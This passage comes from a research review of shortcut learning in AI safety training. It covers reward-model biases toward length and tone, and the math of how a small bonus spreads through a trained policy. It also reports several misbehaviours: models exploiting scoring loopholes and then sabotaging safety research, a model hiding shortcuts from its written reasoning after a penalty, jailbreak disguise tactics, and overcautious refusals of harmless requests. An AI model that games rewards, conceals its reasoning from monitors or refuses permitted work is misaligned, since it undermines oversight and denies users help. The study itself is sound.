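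The effect is also smaller on more realistic tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real users, and the average improvement on these was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model still improved on 14 of the 16, so the effect is not confined to artificial tests, but the overall average probably overstates the benefit to actual users.

Other results from the same work count against the idea that one underlying character determines everything a model does. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 across a large set of alignment evaluations. If a single trait lay behind all the scores, a model that did well on deception should usually do well on reward hacking too. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. Chance alone would almost always have produced a value between −0.019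 and 0.029, so they correctly conclude that the evaluations have something in common. But the connection is weak, since a model's rank on one test accounts for only about 1% of the variation in its rank on another.

The figure may understate the connection, because the models all came from one company and had similar training, and because random error in the evaluations would lower the correlation. But newer models may also do better on many tests for reasons unrelated to character, such as better reasoning, which would raise the correlation. The low correlation does not contradict the training results, since a deliberate change in training can improve many behaviors at once even if they otherwise vary independently. It does mean that a good score on one alignment test is weak evidence of how a model will do on the rest.

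Experience at Anthropic supports this more cautious reading. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey does not dismiss the idea of a general character, having helped propose the persona selection model. These observations also concern a widely used product, where narrow effects are easier to notice than in a single experiment. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* similarly found that training on scenarios like those in a test can suppress the behavior the test measures without improving results on separate audits.

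The odds calculation suggests one reason bad behavior might spread more easily than good. If the odds of a careful character start at 19 to 1, three examples that each favor a careless character by a factor of three lower the careful character's probability from 95% to 41%. Three equally strong examples favoring the careful character raise its odds to 513 to 1, but its probability only rises from 95% to 99.8%. A developer who adds more good examples to a mostly well-behaved model should therefore see little change, because the model already gives the careful character a high probability.

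This does not explain why a model that behaves well in conversation would misbehave as an email agent, unless its character depends on the situation. The odds might be 19 to 1 in an ordinary chat, for example, and much lower in a long task with access to other people's messages. Marks and colleagues cite some evidence for this from Lu and colleagues, who found that emotional conversations and some other kinds could move a model's activations away from the region associated with the Assistant, and that the model then behaved less like an assistant. If character varies in this way, good examples from ordinary chats might affect the model's character only in similar chats. The appearance of a chat would then act like a prompt shortcut that triggers the good behavior.

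Harmful training has clearer effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and the other had been trained on beneficial traits. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Subject | Before reinforcement learning | After beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|---|
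| HealthBench | Health | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | Health | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | General | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | General | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | General | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In the first model, bad medical advice did as much damage to general behavior as to medical answers. The second model also got worse at medicine, but the damage spread much less. Beneficial-trait training may have protected it. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues did not compare it with a model given standard reinforcement learning, and they point out that any long period of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

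Researchers chose the bad medical advice deliberately, whereas a model finds a shortcut on its own. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Jagadeesh and colleagues summarize, studied something closer to a shortcut. They gave models information about reward hacks, which are ways to earn reward without doing the task, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose scoring had loopholes. Exploiting a loophole is a shortcut in the usual sense, because it works only as long as a model can score highly without finishing the task and without anyone noticing. The models learned to exploit the loopholes, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. An intervention similar to inoculation prompting reduced the spread to these other kinds of misbehavior.

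If a toxicity classifier treats the name of a religious group as a sign of abuse, it mislabels some comments about that group, and developers can estimate the damage by collecting such comments. A policy can learn equally narrow shortcuts, such as refusing to help a user kill a Linux process. But if a shortcut also changes the character that the model adopts, it may cause failures in tasks unrelated to the one where the model learned it, which could not have happened with the classifiers in the NLP studies.

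## How do a reward model's shortcuts reach the model it trains?

The reward model is the part of safety training most like the NLI classifiers, so the findings of 2018 to 2020 apply to it most directly. Unlike an NLI classifier's mistakes, which end with a wrong label, a reward model's mistakes can affect the policy trained on its scores.

### What reward models overvalue

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests for shortcuts in much the same way as HANS. It starts with pairs of a better and a worse response and uses a language model to rewrite each response in plainer styles, which gives three versions of each: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In the Easy comparisons, the better response is longer or more formatted. In the Normal comparisons, the styles match, and in the Hard ones, the worse response is longer or more formatted. A reward model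 that scores by length will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) built a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, trained it on about 75,000 preference pairs, and ran this test on it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model scored the better response higher, where chance is 50%.

| Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
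|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 |
| Code | 73.0 | 52.2 | 29.1 |
| Math | 88.7 | 60.6 | 21.4 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

On chat, code and math, the reward model scored far below chance when style favored the wrong response, as BERT did on HANS. Safety prompts were an exception, probably because the difference between refusing and complying is more obvious than a difference in length. But style still had an effect on safety prompts where the right response was to answer. Accuracy on those prompts fell by 21 points between Easy and Hard, so the reward model sometimes scored a long refusal above a short, helpful answer.

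The bias toward length starts in the human judgments. Wang and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues, who found that the longer response was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across several open datasets. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

Tone has a similar effect. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 160,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. The study used GPT-4 Turbo to tag the texts for 19 features, then regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score. Training on these pairs raised the value of harmlessness, the target feature, from −0.85 to 2.09. It lowered the value of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so the trained model still gave eloquent text a higher score.

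The same reward model gave the rejected response a higher score in 26% of the pairs, and rewriting texts in a more positive tone often made its errors worse. Shortcuts don't explain all of these errors. Among the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after this training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, so some of the human labels may be mistaken or arbitrary.

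Agreement with the user can become a shortcut in the same way. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) explain in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that if most preferred responses in the training data agree with the user, a reward model may learn to score responses on agreement itself. It will then misrank responses when the better one tells the user they are mistaken.

### Scoring a response without its prompt

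Gururangan and colleagues tested NLI data by hiding the premise. The equivalent test for a reward model is to hide the prompt and check whether the same response still scores higher. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test, replacing each prompt with others from the same dataset. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and two of its training datasets. With the substitute prompts, the gap between the two responses' scores stayed centered on its original value, so the same response would often have scored higher whatever the user had asked.

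The training loss allows a reward model to ignore the prompt because it depends only on the gap r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). Preference datasets rarely contain the same two responses under two different prompts, let alone with the preference reversed, so the training data has almost no counterexamples to this shortcut.

Mao and colleagues divide each gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not. For responses y₁ and y₂, the prompt-free gap g is the number that satisfies

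average over prompts x of σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − g ) = 1/2

where the average gives more weight to prompts that are likely to have produced the two responses. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, and y₁ leads by 3 points under one and by 1 point under the other. Then g is 2, because σ(1) and σ(−1) average to one half. The first response has a lead of 2 points whatever the prompt, and the prompt adds or subtracts 1. Mao and colleagues trained reward models mainly on pairs with a small prompt-free gap, and report that this improved both the reward models and the policies aligned with them.

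A large prompt-free gap can reflect a real difference in quality rather than a shortcut, since a response full of invented facts is worse under almost any prompt. But whether a refusal is right depends on the request, so a reward model for safety has to take the prompt into account.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, paired responses with the wrong prompts and measured how far reward models' scores fell. The drop might suggest that reward models already take the prompt into account. This is compatible with the result of Mao and colleagues, because a random prompt makes both responses irrelevant and so may lower both scores by about the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt has no effect on the policy, since it doesn't favor any response over the others. The result of Mao and colleagues therefore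 matters more for training a policy.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests the gap more directly. It takes four responses in different styles and pairs each with a prompt that calls for that style. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A scorer that ignored the prompt should get about 50%, because whichever of two responses it favored would be right for one prompt and wrong for the other. Two widely used open reward models scored 70.0% and 64.7% overall, and 73.2% and 66.4% on the safety examples, so they used the prompt but not reliably.

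The reward model in Wang and colleagues' table scored high on safety, usually favoring refusals for the dangerous prompts and answers for the harmless ones, but it could have learned to do this from the responses alone. An answer to a request for a bomb describes how to build a bomb, while an answer to a question about Linux describes a command, so the response reveals what the prompt was. Judging only the response works fairly well for safety, since much of the harm lies in what a response contains. It fails when the harm depends on something only the prompt reveals. For example, if a user says they want to get rid of a neighbor's dog and asks which foods are toxic to dogs, the answer looks like ordinary advice for pet owners.

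### How a small bonus becomes a habit

The standard objective (average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π₀) has an exact solution, which DPO also relies on:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is greatest when π and π* are identical.

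The formula predicts what happens to a cue that the reward model overvalues, such as a closing warning. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's responses contain the cue, and that these responses earn an undeserved bonus b but are otherwise worth the same as the rest. The common part of the reward cancels, and the new share p* satisfies

p* / (1 − p*) = p / (1 − p) × exp( b/β )

If 5% of responses end with a warning before training, the odds of a warning are 1 to 19. With a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.1, training multiplies these odds by e⁵, or about 148. The odds become about 148 to 19, so about 89% of responses end with a warning after training. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds only by e, or about 2.7, and the share rises to about 12.5%. The table shows the new share for several starting points, all with a bonus of 0.5.

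| Share in the reference policy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 92% | 99% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 39% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bonus of 0.5 is realistic. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means that people choose the response with the cue 62% of the time when the two responses are otherwise equal. The 56% to 63% preference for longer responses would correspond to bonuses between 0.24 and 0.53 if length were the only difference. A cue this weak changes a classifier's label only when the rest of the evidence is nearly balanced, but it can appear in nine out of ten responses from a policy trained with a small β. An error that barely lowers the reward model's accuracy can therefore become one of the most visible features of the policy's responses.

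The same calculation applies to refusals. Suppose the reward model adds an undeserved 0.5 points for refusing any prompt that contains "kill", and otherwise scores refusals and answers equally. A policy that refused 5% of questions about killing a Linux process will end up refusing 89% of them. But if the reward model also gives helpful answers 2 points more than refusals, the refusals almost disappear. A biased reward model is most likely to spread cues that can be added without lowering the reward, such as a stock warning, or to affect choices between responses that it scores about equally.

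The size of the rewards matters as well as their order. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically, and so have the same accuracy, but train different policies.

The last row of the table shows how the reference policy can block a shortcut. If the reference policy never produces a certain kind of response, exp(r/β) multiplies a probability of zero, and no bonus can make the response appear. In practice, the cue only has to be rare for the shortcut to be blocked. A training run that samples eight responses to each of 31,000 prompts produces 248,000 responses, so it will probably never sample a kind of response that has a one-in-a-million probability. The reward model may badly overvalue such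 responses without affecting the policy.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy can be misleading. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that during reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, which may differ greatly from the responses in the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that policies could turn out much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score.

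The reference policy provides only limited protection. A cue that starts at 0.1% can reach 13%, and by then the policy produces it often enough to learn from it quickly. The reference policy can also block good behavior. If it never gives a careful partial answer to a dual-use question, training can't reinforce such answers, even if the reward model scores them highly.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

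The obvious remedy for a known bias is to subtract it from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and used the reward

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y)/100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. As λ rose, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. But the confidence that the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the share of open-ended trivia questions it answered correctly fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. On a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect, the score for this fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

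Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias from the reward shifts the pressure of training to another. Dropping qualifications such as "I'm not certain, but" is an easy way to shorten a response, and reward models tend to score confident text well. In the runs without a length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty must have caused the change. It is less clear that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter responses may also give the model less room to recall or work out an answer.

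Biases can shift this way because they are correlated. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could in principle favor flattery. But in the trivia experiment, they found no significant change in how readily the model gave in to the user.

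Correcting a reward model's length bias across a whole benchmark can also leave a bias among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method for removing the correlation between reward and length from a trained reward model. Across all responses on one benchmark, it lowered the average strength of this correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all favored shorter responses after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer responses. Since the policy learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, the correction would have given it a new bias to exploit.

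Lamparth and colleagues prove that better benchmarks of the usual kind cannot solve this problem. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference policy. The reward model, the correction and the benchmark results are the same in all four, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response. The correction works in the first case, works with side effects in the second, moves the bias elsewhere in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth. The developer can tell these cases apart only by training policies with and without the correction, then measuring their true quality and other biases.

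None of the 30 published remedies in the survey came with all of this evidence. Five showed a loss of true quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the trained policy, but their papers did not report enough about other biases to rule out substitution. This standard is demanding, and some of the remedies may well meet it. Still, the survey means that a reward model's improved score on a bias benchmark is weak evidence that the policy will improve.

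### What the proposed remedies fix

Some remedies reweight individual training pairs. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) adapt the method of Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews, but edit the style and keep the content. For each preferred response, they make versions with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing. If such an edit greatly changes the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, the model must be relying on style for that pair, so they give that pair less weight in training.

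When Liu and colleagues calculated these weights once, before training, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons fell from 41.3% to 38.5%. When they updated the weights throughout training, it rose to 50.0%, and accuracy on Easy comparisons barely changed. A reward model's shortcuts develop as it learns, so an untrained model gives little indication of which pairs will cause problems.

Wang and colleagues used a more general approach they call patterning. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the reward model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, then chose weights predicted to improve performance on Hard and worsen it on Easy. Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but on harmless prompts from the safety category, accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

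They traced most of the collapse to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred response was a full answer and the rejected one was a much shorter refusal. Such pairs teach a reward model not to favor needless refusals, but they also support the rule that longer is better, so the method gave them little weight. Restoring their normal weight reversed about two-thirds of the collapse. A policy trained with the first version would probably refuse more harmless requests, although Wang and colleagues did not train one. When they set a separate target for each type of prompt, the loss on harmless safety prompts shrank to 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

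Other remedies are meant to separate what the user wanted from everything else in the response. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a decoder to reconstruct the meaning of the prompt from a response. If the decoder succeeds, the response probably deals with what the user asked, and padding or flattery shouldn't make the reconstruction better. The decoder scored an original response higher than a version with added stylistic flourishes in 87.7% of cases. Lu and colleagues added the decoder's reconstruction error to the reward model's loss.

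This method is hard to apply to safety because a good refusal often says little about the request and can look off-topic, while a dangerous answer stays on topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the extra term off when it conflicts strongly with the human preference. This avoids favoring a dangerous answer for being on topic, but the method then does not help with the pairs in which a refusal looks least relevant.

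Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's internal representation into two parts and compute the score from only one. A second network is trained to predict the human preference from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. This should put everything useful for predicting preferences in the scored part and attributes such as length in the other.

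The table compares these remedies with that of Ye and colleagues, who penalize correlations between the reward and a list of known cues.

| Remedy | Reported effect on the reward model | Test on responses from a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: less weight for style-sensitive pairs | RM-Bench Hard up from 41.3% to 50.0% (4B model) and from 49.8% to 54.4% (8B) | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues: weights chosen to improve Hard | RM-Bench Hard up from 42.4% to 56.6% | None reported |
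| Lu and colleagues: reconstructing the prompt | RewardBench up from 83.2% to 86.8% | Picking the best of several responses gave shorter, better ones |
| Yang and colleagues: two-part representation | Higher accuracy on math and dialogue, less sensitivity to length and flattery | Better policies after PPO |
| Ye and colleagues: penalty on known cues | Higher accuracy on unfamiliar data | Policies depended less on shortcuts |

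The first two remedies have the clearest evidence of reducing style bias in the reward model, but no evidence about policies. The last two have some evidence about policies, though a bias could have moved elsewhere even if the policy improved overall. Monitoring the policy during training may also help. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that responses exploiting the reward model formed a separate cluster in its internal representation, far from the starting model's responses. A developer could treat such a cluster as a warning sign without knowing in advance which cue the policy would exploit.

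No training method can identify a bias shared by every annotator from preference data alone. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a method can separate real preferences from spurious ones by comparing annotators. If one annotator likes long responses and another likes cheerful ones, the method can discard both tastes because the annotators don't share them. But if every annotator is swayed by a confident tone, nothing in their choices distinguishes this from a real preference for confidence, so someone has to decide on other grounds that it should not count.

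### Rubrics and model graders

A rubric is one way to make that decision in writing, since length earns nothing unless a criterion rewards it. There is some evidence that this works. Jagadeesh and colleagues' rubrics for beneficial traits improved their model on many tests unrelated to the training conversations. But a grader still has to judge whether each response meets the criteria, and it can use a shortcut to do so. For example, a criterion might award 0.5 for offering a safe alternative, and the grader might accept any response that contains "Instead, you could". Under the formula for the best policy, this phrase would spread exactly as a closing warning with the same bonus does.

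Rubrics remove some reward shortcuts and move others into the grader's interpretation of the criteria. They still help in one respect, because a developer can check a grader's decision on one criterion more easily than a single score for the whole response. Lamparth and colleagues' proof also applies to rubric scores and language-model graders, so correcting one flaw in a rubric could shift optimization pressure to another flaw.

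Language models used as graders do not clearly outperform trained reward models. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark, where a grader must find the one correct response among four, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1% overall, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5% for Claude Opus 4. On the safety questions, they scored 96.7%, 88.1% and 89.5%, respectively. These graders date from 2025, and current models may do better. Each safety question has one response that declines the request and three that comply, so a grader could probably get a perfect safety score by always favoring refusals.

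Model graders may also share biases with the reward models they replace. In Revel and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model were trained independently but often disagreed with the human annotators on the same pairs. The models may have been right, but a shared bias toward a certain kind of prose would produce the same agreement. Checking one model with another is most informative when their errors are unrelated.

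A penalty can also change what a policy reveals about its shortcuts. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions a shortcut the model is about to take, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

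The penalty discouraged mentioning a shortcut, and a policy can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A classifier with a fixed set of labels can't do this because it outputs only a label. If it calls a film review negative because of the word "horror", a penalty can change that label, but the classifier gives no explanation from which it could learn to omit the reason. When a policy shows fewer signs of a shortcut, a developer has to check the model's actions as well as its account of them.

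## Is safety training data varied enough to rule out shortcuts?

SNLI's premises are photo captions, and its hypotheses average about eight words. Safety datasets are more varied, with requests about drugs, privacy, cybercrime and many other topics, and responses that may run to several paragraphs. This variety could make a rule based on a single word fail often enough for training to correct it, but that depends on which aspects of the data vary.

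Only public datasets allow a direct comparison. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 2,500 crowd workers wrote SNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MultiNLI, which employed 387 workers and took its premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls.

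To build the HH-RLHF dataset, Anthropic had crowd workers chat with a language model and choose between two responses at each turn, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness across 19 categories of harm. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduces WildJailbreak, a set of prompts with one response each.

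| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the text | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 570,000 sentence pairs | Crowd workers, from photo captions | One of three labels |
| MultiNLI | 433,000 sentence pairs | Crowd workers, from ten genres | One of three labels |
| IMDb, as sampled by Kaushik and colleagues | 1,707 reviews | Ordinary film viewers | One of two labels |
| HH-RLHF | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowd workers (prompts), language models (responses) | The preferred kind of response |
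| PKU-SafeRLHF | 44,600 prompts, 166,800 comparisons | Mostly language models | The preferred kind of response |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 prompts with responses | Language models, using real users' tricks | A full response |

The safety datasets are smaller than SNLI, but they cover more topics and require far more varied output. However, their text may not come from more varied sources than SNLI's. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the early HH-RLHF data. Language models wrote over three-quarters of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF and nearly all the text in WildJailbreak.

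The human judgments in preference data are also noisier. In SNLI, individual annotators agreed with the consensus label 89% of the time, while Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their crowd workers and Anthropic's own researchers. Noise matters because the evidence against a shortcut often comes from a few examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and mislabeling one of them turns it into evidence for the shortcut.

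HH-RLHF could also allow a shortcut because its data came from two different tasks. Workers in one task asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful response, while workers in the other tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful response. A reward model trained mainly on one task did much worse than chance on the other, so a model trained on both must infer from the conversation which standard applies. It could do this by judging whether the request is harmful, but it could also learn to recognize how people write when they are trying to provoke a model.

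Company data may be better or worse than this. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, the developers of all frontier models kept their safety training data closed, even when they released the models. Outsiders therefore can't check how large these datasets are, who or what writes them, or how many of their harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

### Topics, situations and exceptions

Training data rules out a shortcut only if it contains exceptions to the correlation the shortcut relies on, such as harmless prompts with alarming words. Varying the topic, from explosives to tax fraud, or the situation, from a single question to a long task in which the model reads email and runs programs, does not guarantee such exceptions. If every prompt containing "kill" is harmful, adding ten topics in which every such prompt is also harmful leaves the rule "refuse if the prompt contains 'kill'" as accurate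 as before. New topics help only if they include exceptions, as gardening might with questions about killing weeds.

MultiNLI added new topics but too few exceptions to SNLI's shortcuts, since its workers wrote hypotheses by the same procedure. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on other datasets. Its AUC was 0.85 on SNLI and about 0.63 on MultiNLI. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random example of a label above a random example of the other labels, so 0.5 is chance. Some writing habits that helped predict the label in hypotheses about photographs therefore also did so in hypotheses about government reports.

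The same classifier scored only 0.51 on JOCI, although these pairs use SNLI captions as premises. An automatic procedure generated the hypotheses, and people judged them afterwards. So the artifacts partly survived a change of topic but almost disappeared when the hypotheses were produced differently. SICK weakens this contrast somewhat, since its hypotheses also came from a different procedure and the classifier still scored 0.63.

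*WildTeaming at Scale* provides a direct test in safety training. WildJailbreak has four parts:

- direct harmful requests
- direct harmless requests that resemble them, such as how to eliminate the risk of bacteria when preparing raw sushi
- harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safety training
- harmless requests in the same kinds of disguise

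The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different parts of WildJailbreak together with about 300,000 general instructions, from which they had removed refusals. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every column. The tests with direct requests come from other benchmarks.

| Safety data added | Disguised harmful, complied | Disguised harmless, refused | Direct harmful, complied | Direct harmless, refused |
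|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 0.8 | 59.1 | 8.4 |
| All four parts | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2 | 54.4 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| Direct requests only | 57.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Disguised requests only | 2.5 | 2.8 | 20.8 | 6.8 |

A model trained only on harmful requests refused 54.4% of disguised harmless requests, apparently because it had learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. The harmful requests covered 13 risk categories, so variety in topics did not prevent the shortcut. Adding harmless requests, both plain and disguised, to the training data cut these refusals to 1.6%, while compliance with disguised harmful requests rose only from 0.2% to 1.7%.

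The harmless look-alikes made much less difference for direct requests, lowering refusals only from 10.0% to 8.8%. A plausible reason is that the general instructions already included ordinary questions with alarming words but few elaborate disguises, so the look-alikes added missing examples only for the disguises. The result comes from a small, older model trained without reinforcement learning. The same method also produced the disguised prompts for training and testing, so the model might do worse on disguises from another source.

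### Why more of the same data keeps an artifact

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explain why a developer can't obtain missing exceptions just by collecting more data in the same way. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single simple feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. With two equally common labels, the condition is

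p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 1/2 for every feature i

where xᵢ = 1 means that the feature is present. For example, "amazing" on its own should not reveal whether a film review is positive, because the word can also appear after a negation or in a sarcastic remark.

Real datasets break this condition because their authors favor some examples over others. Gardner and colleagues model this as rejection sampling. An author draws examples from a balanced source, but whenever an example has feature i and label 0, the author discards it with probability rᵢ and draws again. In safety data, the feature might be the word "bomb" and label 1 might mean "harmful". The discarded examples are then harmless prompts about bombs that the author overlooked, such as questions about the history of a war. For every harmful prompt with the word, only 1 − rᵢ harmless ones remain, so

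p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 1 / (2 − rᵢ)

If the author overlooks 90% of the harmless prompts, about 91% of the remaining prompts with "bomb" are harmful. This share stays about the same whether the author writes a thousand prompts or a million.

More data does make the artifact easier to detect. With n occurrences of a feature, a statistical test flags it when its share with one label exceeds

1/2 + z / (2√n)

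where z sets how strict the test is. With z = 5, the threshold is 75% for a word that occurs 100 times and 52.5% for one that occurs 10,000 times. A word that goes with harmful prompts 60% of the time would therefore pass in a small dataset and fail in a large one.

Models are sensitive to such small imbalances. Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI classifier single words as input and compared the 50 words most strongly tied to each label with the 50 least tied to it. The first group raised the predicted probability of the label by 8 to 15 percentage points. The most strongly tied words included "for", "to" and "there", which few people would think to check. However, one-word inputs are unnatural and may exaggerate the effect these words have in whole sentences.

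More data does increase the absolute number of exceptions, which limits this argument. If 9% of the prompts with "bomb" are harmless, there are 90 exceptions among 1,000 such prompts and 9,000 among 100,000. The Qwen experiments suggested that this number matters more than the share, so a large biased dataset may still teach the right rule if harm is easy to extract. But if the dataset's author never writes a harmless prompt with "bomb", then rᵢ = 1 and the dataset will contain no exceptions, however large it is.

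A developer doesn't need to satisfy the competency condition exactly. Prompts about nerve gas really are harmful more often than prompts about bread, and a dataset in which they weren't would be strange. To rule out a shortcut, the data need enough prompts in which the word appears without the harm or the harm without the word. Cruz and colleagues' results suggest that the amount needed varies widely from one cue to another.

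Using more writers can help, because one may include what another overlooks. It does not help with biases the writers share, for example because they all read the same instructions. That may be why SNLI still had shortcuts with 2,500 workers.

Another remedy is to edit existing examples. Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that the only practical way to turn biased examples into unbiased ones is to make edits that change the label about half the time. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, edits came close to this rate for a typical word, and almost all the artifacts disappeared from the edited questions. In IMDb, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had as many artifacts as the originals. The cues in the original and edited reviews may cancel out, as with Kaushik and colleagues' reviews, so a developer who rewrites harmful prompts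 as harmless ones should keep the originals. The developer should also make some edits that change the wording without changing whether the prompt is harmful.

### Repeated wording and narrow coverage

*WildTeaming at Scale* also examined how many jailbreak tactics appear in public safety data. It used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each prompt, then grouped similar ones. Safe-RLHF is related to PKU-SafeRLHF, and DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts written by people.

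| Source | Prompts examined | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 66 | 1.8 |
| Safe-RLHF | 500 | 84 | 2.1 |
| DAN | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| Real users' chats | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |

The comparison with real users is somewhat unfair, because the researchers kept only user prompts that had drawn a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. It still suggests that the public preference data contains few of the disguises people actually use.

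The safety data had problems besides narrow coverage. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on the preferred responses from HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, together with DAN, it complied with 66% of direct harmful requests, compared with 59.1% when they added no safety data. They suspect that poor responses were the cause, since a preferred response may only be the less bad of two. They had also found responses in another public training mixture that began with a refusal and then complied.

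Developers increasingly use language models to write training data, which makes variety easier to produce but can introduce artifacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had three language models rewrite part of SNLI from the instructions given to the crowd workers, then trained BERT to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

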